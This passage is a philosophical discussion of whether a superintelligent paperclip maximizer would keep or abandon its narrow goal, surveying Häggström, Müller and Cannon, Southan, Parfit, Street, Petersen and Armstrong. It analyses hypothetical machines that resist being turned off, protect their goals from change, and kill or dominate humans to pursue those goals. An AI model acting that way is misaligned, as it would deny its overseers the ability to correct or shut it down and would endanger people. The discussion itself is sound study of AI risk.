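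A better example for Müller and Cannon would be a general who asks whether her side deserves to win. There have been such generals, but they could usually appeal to something besides winning, such as civilian lives or the justice of the cause. It isn't clear what a machine that cares about only one thing would appeal to.

### What a Go machine could think

Müller and Cannon illustrate the dilemma with a hugely improved version of AlphaGo that wants only to win at Go. They say that, according to the standard story, this machine can think that it would win if it bribed its opponent, and that it could rob a bank to get the money. It can also think that it won't win if someone turns it off, that dominating the world would improve its chances, and that it should kill all humans for the same reason.

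Other thoughts are supposedly inaccessible to the machine. Müller and Cannon list ten, including that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that stabbing people hurts them and is therefore best avoided, that killing all humans has negative utility, and that some things are more important than winning at Go. They call the line between the two lists arbitrary. A machine that considers robbing a bank to win a board game is already reasoning about things outside the game, so it is hard to see what would stop it from also considering that some things matter more than winning.

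However, most of these thoughts can be sorted by whether they help a machine predict what leads to winning. A machine looking for ways to win will take an interest in those that do, including the bank robbery and several of the thoughts on the forbidden list. If it plans to bribe or stab people, it will benefit from knowing that stabbing hurts, that people value honourable play and that they resist anyone who violates their rights. It would even have a use for "consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones", another item on the list, since an agent with conflicting goals undoes its own work. Müller and Cannon are right that a mind closed to all ten thoughts would be a poor sort of superintelligence, but their opponents don't need to defend such a mind.

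Häggström distinguishes two meanings of "accessible". A claim is weakly accessible to a machine if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is true. All the thoughts on both lists are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them and a superintelligence can consider whatever people can.

Strong accessibility, by contrast, can fall as intelligence rises. Häggström's example is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. A very stupid agent might come to believe this, but a very intelligent one would not, because intelligence includes the ability to avoid false conclusions. If the Go machine never concludes that killing all humans has negative utility, that may be because the claim is false.

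Häggström rejects the claim that killing everyone has negative utility, "everything else being equal", at least when utility is measured by the machine's goal. If its only goal is to win games, "negative utility" means fewer wins. "Everything else being equal" holds the number of wins fixed, so killing everyone has a utility of exactly zero.

This is a little too quick. Müller and Cannon surely didn't mean fewer Go victories when they wrote "negative utility", so showing that their claim is false in that sense doesn't refute it. Häggström also considers a reading on which the claim is that killing all humans would reduce the world's pleasure minus its suffering. He thinks the machine could easily work out that this is true, but would answer, in effect, "Yes, but so what". On either reading, the machine would keep playing, because it would find the claim either false or true but irrelevant.

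Häggström accepts that this could fail if there are moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey. If there are no such truths, the Go machine can think every thought on the list and still have no motive to act on the ones about honour and suffering.

### Able, willing, likely to change

Müller and Cannon argue that anyone who applies the orthogonality thesis to general intelligence must claim one of four things about intelligent agents: that they can't reflect on their goals, that they can but wouldn't, that they would but would never revise a goal as a result, or that they would revise it but not act on the revision. They find all four implausible because people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. For example, someone brought up to count grains of sand could reconsider that goal and stop counting.

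Häggström immediately drops two of the four options. A superintelligence can, by definition, reflect on its goals. He also takes a machine's goal to be whatever its actions work towards, so a machine that "revised" its goal and then carried on as before would not have revised it.

Häggström thinks it is an open question whether a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal. It would examine its instrumental goals all the time, since choosing good ones is a large part of intelligence. People seem to find it useful to step back occasionally and look at their lives as a whole, and they do so more than other animals. Häggström admits that it takes wild extrapolation to conclude from this that a superintelligence would do so even more, and he suspects that the answer may depend on the machine's design.

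Even a machine that was certain to reflect on its goal eventually might do so too late. A paperclip maximizer could spend its time finding steel and building factories first, and might not question the value of paperclips until a million years after it had used up the Earth.

Häggström puts most weight on the remaining possibility, that a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal and keep it. The human examples don't settle this, because a paperclip maximizer would judge an alternative goal very differently than a person would.

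### Judging the new goal by the old one

Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer that wonders whether it ought to preserve ecosystems instead. It knows a great deal about both activities and can predict what would happen if it adopted either goal. With invented numbers, its predictions might look like this:

| | Paperclips made | Hectares of forest saved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000,000 | 0 |
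| Switch to preserving ecosystems | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The thousand paperclips in the second row are the ones the machine would make before the switch took effect. When it chooses between the rows, it has not yet changed its goal, so it still compares them by the number of paperclips. It keeps its goal because doing so leads to a million paperclips rather than a thousand.

An agent that cared about forests would choose by the right-hand column and switch, but this machine would start using that column only after switching, and it has to choose before then. More intelligence would make the numbers more accurate without changing which column the machine uses. The machine might also predict that after switching it would be delighted with its forests and embarrassed by its paperclip years, but it would still judge that future by its paperclips, and there would be very few of them.

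This is the mechanism behind goal integrity, one of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list. Writers on AI often illustrate it with Gandhi, who would have refused a pill that made him want to kill people. He would have refused even if told that he would enjoy killing after taking it, because he cared about the people he would kill.

Under this mechanism, the machine would still change its goal if doing so led to more paperclips, which might happen if a stronger machine threatened it. Apart from such special situations, Häggström expects a superintelligence to change its final goal rarely or never.

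Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* supports a weaker claim. Gallow used decision theory to study an agent whose basic desires are selected at random, and found that instrumental rationality would bias its choices towards preserving those desires. This doesn't guarantee that the agent would keep its desires, but the result isn't specific to the goal of making paperclips.

### Lindenfors's question

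The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't give up its interest in office supplies. He suggested that it could surely see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal by some more fundamental measure of value, and then adopt that goal.

Häggström replied that a machine that did this would never have had paperclip maximization as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make as many paperclips as possible until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that instead".

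In one respect, this argument succeeds by definition. If we say that any machine that gives up paperclips for a worthier goal was never a paperclip maximizer, then no machine can count as a paperclip maximizer that adopted a worthier goal.

The definition doesn't establish which kind of goal a superintelligence would have. Lindenfors could accept it and still ask whether a superintelligence could have the unconditional goal, or whether every sufficiently intelligent machine would have the kind with an escape clause. Häggström concedes that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which is part of the theory he is defending.

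Watching the machine might not reveal whether it has the escape clause either. A machine with the clause and one without it would both make paperclips, and they might be indistinguishable until the one with the clause found a goal it considered worthier.

Still, the reply has substance, because it draws attention to what the escape clause must contain. When Häggström writes out the conditional goal, he leaves a gap in square brackets for a "fundamental measure of worthiness", which must be filled before the machine can use the clause. If the measure were human welfare, the machine might well become a benefactor, but if it were the number of staples, the machine would give up paperclips for staples. Lindenfors assumes that the machine already has a measure that favours ecosystems. Intelligence alone wouldn't give it one, unless there are moral truths after all, which Häggström doubts.

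### The timing problem

The argument for goal integrity depends on the premise that an agent makes a mistake if it drops its goal when keeping it would serve that goal better. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) reject this premise in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis relies only on means-rationality, which they argue doesn't forbid an agent from abandoning a goal.

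Southan and colleagues give the example of Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents her with it. On Monday night she reconsiders this goal and abandons it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake and she declines. She does nothing wrong on Tuesday, because she no longer has the goal, and she did nothing wrong on Monday, because nobody offered her any cake. They conclude that Ronya never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time.

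The natural response is that Ronya went wrong on Monday, when she set herself up to refuse the cake. The paper calls this the delay objection and accepts that it is normally irrational to give up something one will need later. If Ronya meant to eat cake on Tuesday and had her jaw wired shut on Monday, that would be a mistake. But the paper makes an exception when she gives up the goal itself, because then she never fails at a goal she still has.

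A critic in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* isn't convinced, and adapts another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows that she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She doesn't press it, and the wall stays unfinished. The critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press, because she still wants a blue wall then and can see that she won't get one without pressing. Means-irrationality is failing to take the necessary means to a goal, and this can happen long before the goal goes unmet. Someone who wants to go to Rome and burns his ticket is irrational when he lights the match, even if he no longer wants to go by the time the train leaves.

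The critic seems to be right, at least about paperclip maximizers. Such a machine's goal is for the world to contain as many paperclips as possible, not merely to avoid failing at whatever goals it has at the time. A future without paperclips is therefore bad by its present goal, even if nobody in that future minds.

A commenter in the same discussion puts the difference into symbols. Let s_t be the state of the world at time t, V_0 the agent's present way of valuing states, and V_t the way it will value them at time t. An agent could try to maximize the expected value of either of these sums:

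Σ V_0(s_t)  or  Σ V_t(s_t).

With V_0, the agent judges the whole future by its present values, so it has a reason to protect them. An agent using V_t has no attachment to its present values, because it judges each moment by the values it will have by then, but it doesn't become wise or kind either. As the commenter points out, it would want to give itself goals that are very easy to achieve. A paperclip maximizer of this sort might decide to value things exactly as they are and stop making paperclips.

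Other commenters suspect that the argument works only for an extremely myopic agent. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips, but one also changes the agent's goal to making cakes. An agent that counts only the paperclips from its next action has no reason to prefer either, while one that counts all the paperclips it will ever make avoids the action that changes its goal. Temporal myopia can therefore remove an agent's reason to preserve its goal, and a machine that ignores the future may be easier to persuade to change its goal than one that plans ahead. Planning just two steps ahead would usually restore that reason, since an agent whose goal changed in the first step might not make paperclips in the second.

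Southan replies that the argument concerns only what instrumental rationality requires. It isn't about myopic agents and doesn't predict what any agent will do. He grants that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and so is usually rational. He also says that "timing problem" is no longer the best name, because he rewrote the argument after his supervisor persuaded him that timing wasn't the real issue.

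The main issue seems to be what it takes to have a goal. Southan defines a goal as an end that an agent intends to bring about, and he thinks a machine without feelings might have goals without caring about them in the way Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. One of his critics answers that a goal that doesn't motivate an agent as a desire would is hardly a goal. An employee who tells his boss that finishing a report is his goal, but has no desire to finish it, is probably lying. Machines may differ from employees, but an agent whose goal had no influence on its decisions about next year would be unlikely to carry out a long plan, and the catastrophe scenarios are about machines that can carry out such plans.

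Southan and his critics end up disagreeing less than they did at first. One critic suggests that AI systems will probably judge the future by their present values, because people mostly do, current systems seem to do so a little, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. Southan finds this plausible, but he objects to deriving it from instrumental rationality alone, since Bostrom's thesis is supposed to cover even minds unlike anything people know.

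That limits the thesis, but it gives little support to the view that a superintelligence would outgrow the goal of making paperclips. If means-rationality permits a machine to abandon its goal, it equally permits the machine to keep it, so the critics still need to explain why the machine would abandon it.

### Minds whose goals can move

People do give up goals, and Müller and Cannon mention one common occasion, when two goals conflict and a person has to decide which matters more. A lawyer who leaves her firm to see more of her children is judging her career by something else she already cares about. A single-minded machine has no second final goal by which to judge the first, so it can't carry out the reflection that the critics expect to cure its single-mindedness.

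But people also change without consulting a standard they already accept, when they drift, make new friends or get bored. Häggström thinks this happens because people are confused about their final goals, if they have any. They try out one purpose after another until something suits them, and other people can easily influence them. He thinks a paperclip maximizer would be rigid because it would know exactly what its goal is. The closest human comparison he offers is a heroin addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for the next shot.

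The comparison to addiction is awkward for him, since many addicts hate their craving and try hard to overcome it. They can do so because they also want other things, such as their health and their families' approval. A creature that had only ever wanted heroin would have no reason to resist the craving. Whether a superintelligence would resemble the addict or this creature depends on how it came to have its goals. The argument from goal integrity applies only if it resembles the creature.

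The mathematics of decision-making allows a machine's values to change as it learns. In the usual theory, an agent updates its probabilities on evidence and leaves its utilities alone. Formally, it could instead keep its probabilities fixed and update its utilities. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Olav Vassend, who finds it puzzling that the literature has almost completely neglected this alternative. The agent would need a rule for updating its utilities, and that rule would largely determine what values it ended up with. A rule that moved its values towards whatever people approve of would produce something like Russell's deferential machine, while another rule might make them narrower.

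Häggström, following a suggestion from the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong, pictures a self-revising machine's final goal as a point moving through a space of possible goals. Points where it could come to rest are called convergence points. If the orthogonality thesis is right, most points in the space are convergence points. If there is a single moral truth that every sufficiently intelligent agent would find and obey, there is only one. The goal might also wander forever, or there might be some intermediate number of convergence points, each surrounded by a region from which goals drift towards it. In that case engineers would have to find out which convergence points are good and give the machine a starting goal in a region that leads to one of them.

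The critics claim that a machine whose goal was to maximize paperclips would not keep that goal. It may well be that few machines would ever adopt it, particularly if their goals start out as a mixture of many human concerns. But a machine that did adopt it, and judged the future by it, would have the usual reason to keep it, which is that replacing it would probably lead to fewer paperclips.

A superintelligence that replaced its goal would not necessarily choose a better one. *Fully Autonomous AI*, a paper discussed in *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, takes a view of intelligence close to the critics'. It holds that a machine that must maximize one fixed value lacks full autonomy, and that a genuine intelligence could adopt and drop goals in light of its values. But it concludes that attempts to make superintelligence safe by choosing its goals are bound to fail, since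 humanity may have no control over those values. A machine that could reason its way out of making paperclips could also abandon a goal that its makers had chosen well.

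## Is a narrow goal irrational in itself?

A paperclip maximizer that judges every alternative by its effect on paperclips has no reason of its own to stop. A critic can still call the goal a mistake, just as a wrong sum is a mistake even if the person who did it is satisfied. If some final goals are irrational in themselves, a flawless reasoner presumably wouldn't have them.

### Hume and Kant

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that reason cannot supply final goals, writing that "Reason is, and ought only to be, the slave of the passions." *What might superintelligences value?* (2015), a short essay on Oxford University Press's blog, explains the idea by contrasting beliefs with desires. People should change a belief that doesn't fit the world, but when a desire doesn't fit, the natural response is to change the world.

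Learning can still change what people want. A reader of the essay gives the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of gin until they find out that it contains gasoline. But the drinker's final goal, perhaps a pleasant evening, stays the same. On Hume's view, information can correct the choice of means but can't show that the final goal is mistaken.

Immanuel Kant thought that some ends are contrary to reason itself. Under his categorical imperative, people must act only on principles they could will everyone to follow, and must never treat a person merely as a means. It applies to anyone who can reason, whatever they want. According to the essay, Kant's followers believe that some things are worth wanting and that the desires of rational beings will converge on them. The same reader objects that the imperative is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end.

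If the reader is right, Kant would not object to making paperclips, only to turning people into paperclips against their will. A Kantian superintelligence might then keep its single goal but refuse to pursue it at other people's expense.

If Hume is right, a superintelligence could have whatever values its makers or its training gave it, and thinking harder would not improve them. If Kant is right, machines might become more moral as they became more intelligent, but this also assumes that intelligence brings rationality in Kant's demanding sense and that such rationality leads to moral conduct. Someone could accept the second assumption and still doubt that skill at prediction and planning amounts to what Kant meant by reason.

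The essay grants that "a myopic machine could be superintelligent in practice". Such a machine would be extremely efficient at achieving its goals but would have no rational sophistication, so Kant's argument would not apply to it. The essay argues that Kant's argument does apply to any reliably friendly machine, because reliable friendliness requires understanding from the inside what it is like to have goals and suffer setbacks, and only a rational agent could understand this. Such agents might then converge on some cosmic purpose in which people don't matter, leaving humanity worse off than if nobody had tried to make them friendly. It is doubtful that reliable friendliness requires this kind of understanding, since a vet can reliably look after horses without knowing what it is like to be one. But the essay is right that rational agents could agree with one another and still disagree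 with humans.

### Pain on future Tuesdays

The best-known case against Hume is in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It describes a man who cares about the quality of his future experiences in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care at all about pleasure or pain on future Tuesdays. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone.

Suppose he needs an operation that will cause 100 units of pain on Tuesday or 1 unit on Wednesday. On Sunday he gives the Tuesday pain no weight and counts the Wednesday pain as 1 unit, so he books Tuesday. He knows that the operation will hurt more on Tuesday and that he will be the one in pain, so his indifference is a fact about what he cares about, not the result of confusion.

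Most people find this preference crazy. The man dislikes pain because of how it feels, and it will feel the same on a Tuesday. If his preference is irrational, Hume's account of rationality leaves something out, because he has made no mistake about the facts or the means to his ends. And if one final goal can be irrational, perhaps the goal of making paperclips at the expense of every conscious creature is irrational too.

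However, a critic who wants to extend the argument from indifference to pain on future Tuesdays to the goal of making paperclips needs to say what is wrong with both. Adams (1989) accepts that ultimate aims can be irrational but finds little in the book that helps to develop a plausible general test of when they are.

The most obvious explanation is that the man's attitude is arbitrary. He cares about pain in general but makes an exception that nothing in that concern justifies. But the paperclip maximizer makes no exceptions. It values every paperclip equally, regardless of when or where it exists. It couldn't explain why it prefers paperclips to staples, but people who value happiness for its own sake may also be unable to explain why they do. If rational goals only had to be simple and free of odd exceptions, the paperclip maximizer would meet that standard more easily than most people.

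The critic could instead say that only certain things, such as good experiences, are worth wanting for their own sake, and that paperclips are not among them. This may well be true, but it is a claim about value, and someone convinced by the Tuesday case could still reject it.

Bostrom doesn't need to settle the matter, because his thesis is about intelligence, not rationality. He allows that the man may lack some sensitivity to "objective reason", but says the man could still be excellent at finding means to his ends.

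### Eccentrics who make no mistakes

The philosopher Sharon Street went further in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She defended what she called "ideally coherent eccentrics", people with bizarre attitudes who have made no error of fact or logic. She imagined such people in detail and considered whether they still seemed irrational.

One of them, Hortense, schedules painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, as Petersen (2016) recounts in *Superintelligence as superethical*. She knows that when the day arrives she will be horrified and cancel, so she has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. But on Tuesday she will remember every detail of the plan and try to escape. Street describes her as "a person at war with herself", and she can seem like two agents sharing a body.

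Petersen uses the example of Hortense to argue against Bostrom. Bostrom holds that an agent has an instrumental reason to keep its final goals, but Hortense's goals change twice a week. By his standard she is bad at instrumental reasoning, so her irrationality isn't confined to a separate moral faculty. This is a good point about the man in the original example, whose attitude also changes every Tuesday. It doesn't carry over to a paperclip maximizer, because its goal is the same every day and it has no future self with conflicting goals to work against.

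Street's other character, Indy, is more stable. Some strange evolutionary history has given him a psychology that changes every seven days. He still feels pain on Tuesdays, but he doesn't mind it beforehand, at the time or afterwards, so he has no inner conflict about it. His attitude is unusual, but it is hard to find anything irrational in it.

Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. He cares about distress, which is an ordinary thing to care about, and he happens not to feel any on Tuesdays. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain.

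Chappell argues that a proper test needs someone who would suffer just as much on Tuesday as on any other day and who discounts that suffering simply because of the day. He therefore offers Indy a choice between two sessions in a machine that can produce any experience. The Tuesday session would first convince Indy that it was Wednesday, so that his usual calm didn't set in, and then give him intense suffering. The Wednesday session would give him only moderate suffering. If Indy chooses the Wednesday session, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses the Tuesday session, he no longer looks reasonable.

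This seems to show that Indy is too sane to vindicate the attitude Street set out to defend. But as Chappell says, the judgment that someone who chooses the agony is irrational is still an intuition. That person has true beliefs, wants the same thing throughout the week and carries out his plans without contradiction. Even if he is irrational, it is unclear what reasoning could change his mind.

The same difficulty faces the modern Kantians. Petersen cites Christine Korsgaard as perhaps the best defender of the view that merely being an agent with a consistent policy for acting commits one to morality. Allan Gibbard answered her with a coherent Caligula, an emperor who seeks to maximize suffering and whose plans are all consistent with one another. If Caligula is possible, consistency doesn't guarantee morality. A paperclip maximizer is a less extreme case, because a universe full of paperclips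 would satisfy its goal even if nobody suffered.

### From moral truth to moral behaviour

Some critics don't claim that a narrow goal is incoherent. They think that a superintelligence would learn that paperclips are not worth killing for, as it would learn anything else that is true. Their argument has three premises:

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
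3. Discovering them would move it to act on them.

The three premises together imply that a superintelligence would behave morally. Häggström calls them the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He made an exception for moral truths in his argument for stable goals.

An anti-realist rejects the first premise and says that moral judgments express or depend on people's attitudes, so there is no further truth for the machine to find. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which about 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, which the first premise requires. About 26% favoured anti-realism.

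Someone can accept that there are moral truths and still doubt that intelligence leads to them. The better reason for doubt is that moral arguments have to start from some moral judgments, and a mind that started from very strange ones might only make them more consistent. A weaker reason is that no experiment can show whether cruelty is wrong. Experiments can't settle much of mathematics either, and nobody doubts that a superintelligence would be good at that. Still, it would be odd for the whole case for danger to depend on a superintelligence being bad at ethics.

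There is even some evidence that moral and other kinds of thinking develop together. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton, who suggests, based on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, that learning to respond to the morally relevant features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's point that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany, though Werner Heisenberg is a striking exception. But those scientists already had families, friends and sympathies that their intelligence could work on, so we can learn little from them about a mind that starts without any.

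Dung replies that this evidence concerns moral understanding, while the orthogonality thesis concerns motivation. A superintelligence might give the best answers to questions about what one ought to do, and write excellent papers on ethics, without wanting to act on any of them. This reply to Railton is a little quick, because he writes of responding to moral features, and responding could include acting. But Railton's claim is about how such systems are likely to develop by default, and he doesn't rule out that someone could build an intelligent machine without moral concern.

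The third premise is meant to link understanding to motivation. It rests on moral internalism, which in its strong form says that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. In the same survey, about 41% of metaethicists favoured internalism and about 45% opposed it. If views on realism and internalism were independent, about 27% would accept both (0.65 × 0.41). The real figure is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

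Many internalists also hold only a weaker version. They say that moral judgment motivates people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other desires can outweigh that motivation. A superintelligence need not be psychologically normal, and its desire for paperclips might be very strong.

Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument and finds that it still doesn't help. An amoralist, perhaps a professor of moral philosophy, might say all the right things about right and wrong but be completely unmoved by them. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist. They say that she isn't making genuine moral judgments, because she uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. They can say the same about a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. Their theory affects how we describe the machine but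 doesn't rule out its behavior.

Whether the third premise is true depends on what counts as discovering a moral truth. If being able to state and defend the truth is enough, a superintelligence may well discover it and not be moved. If discovering it also requires being moved by it, the premise is true by definition, but then it is unclear why great intelligence should guarantee such discoveries.

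A realist may answer that the machine would then lack moral knowledge that ordinary people have, which seems strange for a superintelligence. Perhaps it would, but it could still predict exactly which acts people would call wrong and what they would do about them, so it would make just as many paperclips without that knowledge.

This makes the third premise the weakest one for an artificial agent. In humans, moral beliefs usually come with sympathy, upbringing and a wish for approval, so it is hard to tell whether the beliefs motivate people by themselves. A machine could acquire the beliefs without the rest. Its training could also give it some concern for people, but that concern would not come from moral insight. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, judged that more intelligent machines were unlikely to come to value human welfare for its own sake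 unless somebody deliberately designed them to do so.

Bostrom points out that the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view that beliefs can't motivate action without a desire, though critics sometimes suppose that refuting Hume would defeat it. Even if some beliefs can motivate action on their own, a superintelligence might have other desires strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Its mind might also be so alien that it contained nothing much like human beliefs and desires, and yet it might steer the world very effectively. Showing that moral beliefs can motivate some agents excludes none of these possibilities, and a critic would have to exclude them all to rule out a superintelligent paperclip maximizer.

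Even if all three premises were true, the machine's good behaviour might not include keeping people alive. Häggström describes a passage in Bostrom's 2014 book about what would follow if the correct morality were to maximize pleasure. A machine that obeyed it would try to convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggests setting aside the Milky Way for human beings and giving up the rest of the accessible universe to maximizing pleasure. The machine would then have an objectively correct goal and still be as single-minded as a paperclip maximizer.

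### Petersen's coherence argument

Petersen tries to derive ethics from intelligence without assuming that there are moral truths that would motivate the machine. He relies mostly on claims that Bostrom accepts.

He starts by pointing out that the instruction to maximize paperclips is unclear. Do staples count? Does a paperclip count if it is 20 nanometres long, or if it snaps at a touch? Does it count if it could never clip anything, because all the paper and everyone who might have used it have been turned into more paperclips? Programmers could answer some of these questions in advance, but not all, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

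It seems impossible for a machine to correct its final goal. As Häggström argues in his reply to Lindenfors, any standard it used to do so would be its real final goal, and without a standard the change would be arbitrary. Yet people seem to learn final goals. Scrooge, for example, comes to value warmth and company over money, and most readers think he has improved. One could say that he always wanted happiness and only found a better means to it, but "happiness" is too vague to have guided him.

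Petersen thinks the standard is coherence. A reasoner adjusts its beliefs, plans and goals until they support one another, and treats none of them as beyond revision. Coherence can guide the process, he argues, but is too formal to be a goal itself. He sees the same kind of reasoning in a design that Bostrom favours, in which the machine is unsure which utility function it ought to have. It values a possible world *w* at

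V(w) = Σ P(Uᵢ | w) × Uᵢ(w),

where the Uᵢ are the candidate utility functions and P(Uᵢ | w) is the probability that Uᵢ is the right one if the world is *w*. A rule called the value criterion determines these probabilities.

The next step in the argument concerns what counts as the same agent. Software can copy itself, merge and swap memories, so a machine planning for the future would have little reason to care whether it or a descendant finished its work. Bostrom suggests that it may make more sense to follow "teleological threads", which are held together by shared values rather than by a body or a memory. Petersen adds that these threads also extend into the past. The machine designs its successors to pursue its goals, and it can see that its makers designed it to pursue theirs. It would therefore look to its makers to learn its goal, and would realize that they wanted useful paperclips.

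The maker might have built the machine to take revenge on the boss of an office supply store. But she had predecessors too, and the machine would find no sharp line between her goals and everyone else's. It would end up looking for a goal that made the best sense of what all creatures want, and Petersen thinks this search is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

The step from successors back to predecessors is the least convincing part of the argument. An agent cares about its successors because they will pursue its goal, which gives it no reason to pursue its predecessors' goals. A woman whose parents raised her to run the family shop can become a dentist without being incoherent, however well she understands their plan. And if agents belong to the same thread because they share values, makers who want something different from the machine are not part of its thread.

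Nor does coherence settle how to treat an unclear goal. Suppose the machine thinks it 95% likely that only usable paperclips count, and 5% likely that anything of the right shape does. A modest plan makes 10,000 usable paperclips and leaves people alone. A ruthless plan turns everything, people included, into a million paperclips that nobody is left to use. With these invented numbers, the formula gives

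modest: 0.95 × 10,000 + 0.05 × 10,000 = 10,000

ruthless: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,000.

The machine prefers the ruthless plan although it rates the reading behind that plan as almost certainly wrong. The designers could avoid this by scoring each plan as a fraction of the best possible result on each reading. If these two plans are the only ones available, the modest plan scores about 0.95 and the ruthless one 0.05. Both methods are coherent, so the designers need something other than coherence to choose between them. Petersen himself says it is a mystery how anyone would specify the value criterion.

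The argument doesn't apply to a machine whose only goal is already coherent. Suppose engineers define a paperclip by its alloy, shape and size, each to a given tolerance, and the machine's only goal is to maximize the number of objects that fit this definition. The goal leaves nothing to interpret, and a single, unchanging goal can't conflict with other goals or with itself over time. The machine would still use coherence to improve its beliefs and plans, which would make it a more efficient paperclip maximizer.

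Petersen admits that in this case "we would still be in serious trouble". He is inclined to think that such a simple goal could not support a genuine mind, because the wide range of means a superintelligence must be able to use might give its goal complex content too. He doesn't claim to have shown this. He put the chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical at about 30%, lower than he would have said before he read Bostrom's book.

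## Does the argument prove too much?

Petersen's suspicion about simple goals and the boldest version of the critics' argument both cover every mind that anyone could make. If great intelligence always removes narrow goals, then no method can produce a superintelligent paperclip maximizer, whether engineers design it, train it or let it evolve. Some defenders of the orthogonality thesis think this consequence is absurd and therefore reject the claim that implies it.

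Armstrong (2012) argued in *Non-orthogonality implies uncontrollable superintelligence* that if every superintelligence inevitably comes to follow the true morality, its creators can't prevent this and so can't control it. A reader replied that people who expect such a conversion usually welcome it. Armstrong said he knew quite a few philosophers who believed both that a superintelligence would find the true morality and that people could control it. The reductio is a problem for people who hold both beliefs, but it needs less welcome consequences to trouble anyone else.

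### A million years of failure

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), supplies a list of them. By "intelligence" he means instrumental intelligence, which he also calls efficiency. Suppose someone denies that an efficient agent could have a certain goal G, and let G be making as many paperclips as possible. That person must also accept the following:

1. No efficient algorithm that could run in the real world has this goal.
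2. A being with this goal and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to design such an algorithm.
3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail, even with a million years, huge resources and great knowledge of AI.
4. A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve the goal itself could not do so.
5. No alien society could do so either.
6. No pattern of rewards could train an efficient agent to pursue the goal.
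7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could produce such an agent.

Armstrong says that the later claims all follow from the first and only illustrate how strong it is, so the list contains just one argument.

The society in the third item doesn't have to care about paperclips. A powerful and truthful being might promise it great rewards for a working design, threaten destruction for failure, and guarantee that nobody would ever run the design. The society would then have a strong reason to succeed and no moral reason to hold back. The fourth item is shakier. Armstrong thinks it contradicts everything we know about human nature, but a commenter on the 2012 draft of *General purpose intelligence* objects that human societies would accept very few goals in the long run. If a society made paperclips because of fear or money, they would be only an instrumental goal.

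Another commenter on the draft objects that the claims on the list are extraordinary when made about a randomly chosen goal, but that denying the orthogonality thesis only requires them to be true of at least one goal, which is much easier to believe. The objection is correct, and it helps anyone who merely suspects that a few odd goals are impossible. It doesn't help critics of the paperclip maximizer, because their claim is about a specific goal.

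A society could try to build a perpetual motion machine for a million years and fail, and this wouldn't be absurd, because physics rules the machine out. The society would presumably also fail to build a brilliant machine that believed that 2 + 2 = 5. Yudkowsky concedes that one popular argument for orthogonality, the enormous number of possible minds, would support the machine with the bad arithmetic about as well. But he thinks preferences differ from arithmetic, because engineers can change what an agent prefers without affecting its predictions about matter, while they have no similar way to change its arithmetic and leave the rest of its thinking intact.

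The million years therefore make the argument vivid but prove little on their own. The critics need to show that something about intelligence rules out the goal of making paperclips, as the laws of physics rule out perpetual motion.

### Designers who see it coming

Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for machines that people build. Large categories of goals might be out of reach, which he calls incompleteness, or every superintelligence that people design might end up with one of a few goals, which he calls convergence. Most critics have convergence in mind, since they expect machines to become moral, not just to avoid goals such as making paperclips.

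If the convergence thesis is true, even designers who know about it can't prevent convergence. A team that wants a paperclip maximizer and has read the critics might expect its machine to become kinder as it gets smarter. It could program the machine not to care about morality, test each version for signs of kindness, and go back to an earlier version whenever it found any. According to the thesis, these precautions would fail, and similar ones would fail for the vast majority of goals. A machine that improved itself would also fail to preserve its goal, even though it would have the reason Häggström describes for protecting it.

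Engineers often fail to give a machine the goal they intended, but Armstrong points out that accidents and faulty code ought to produce a wider variety of goals. Someone who doubts the team's competence therefore has no reason to expect every mistake to produce a benevolent machine.

A commenter on the draft of *General purpose intelligence* offers a better explanation of why the team might fail. Perhaps no machine can improve itself past a certain point without "philosophical ability", a talent for solving confusing problems that nobody can state formally. If that ability also reliably led a mind to one particular goal, the designers couldn't get a machine past that point without its goal changing.

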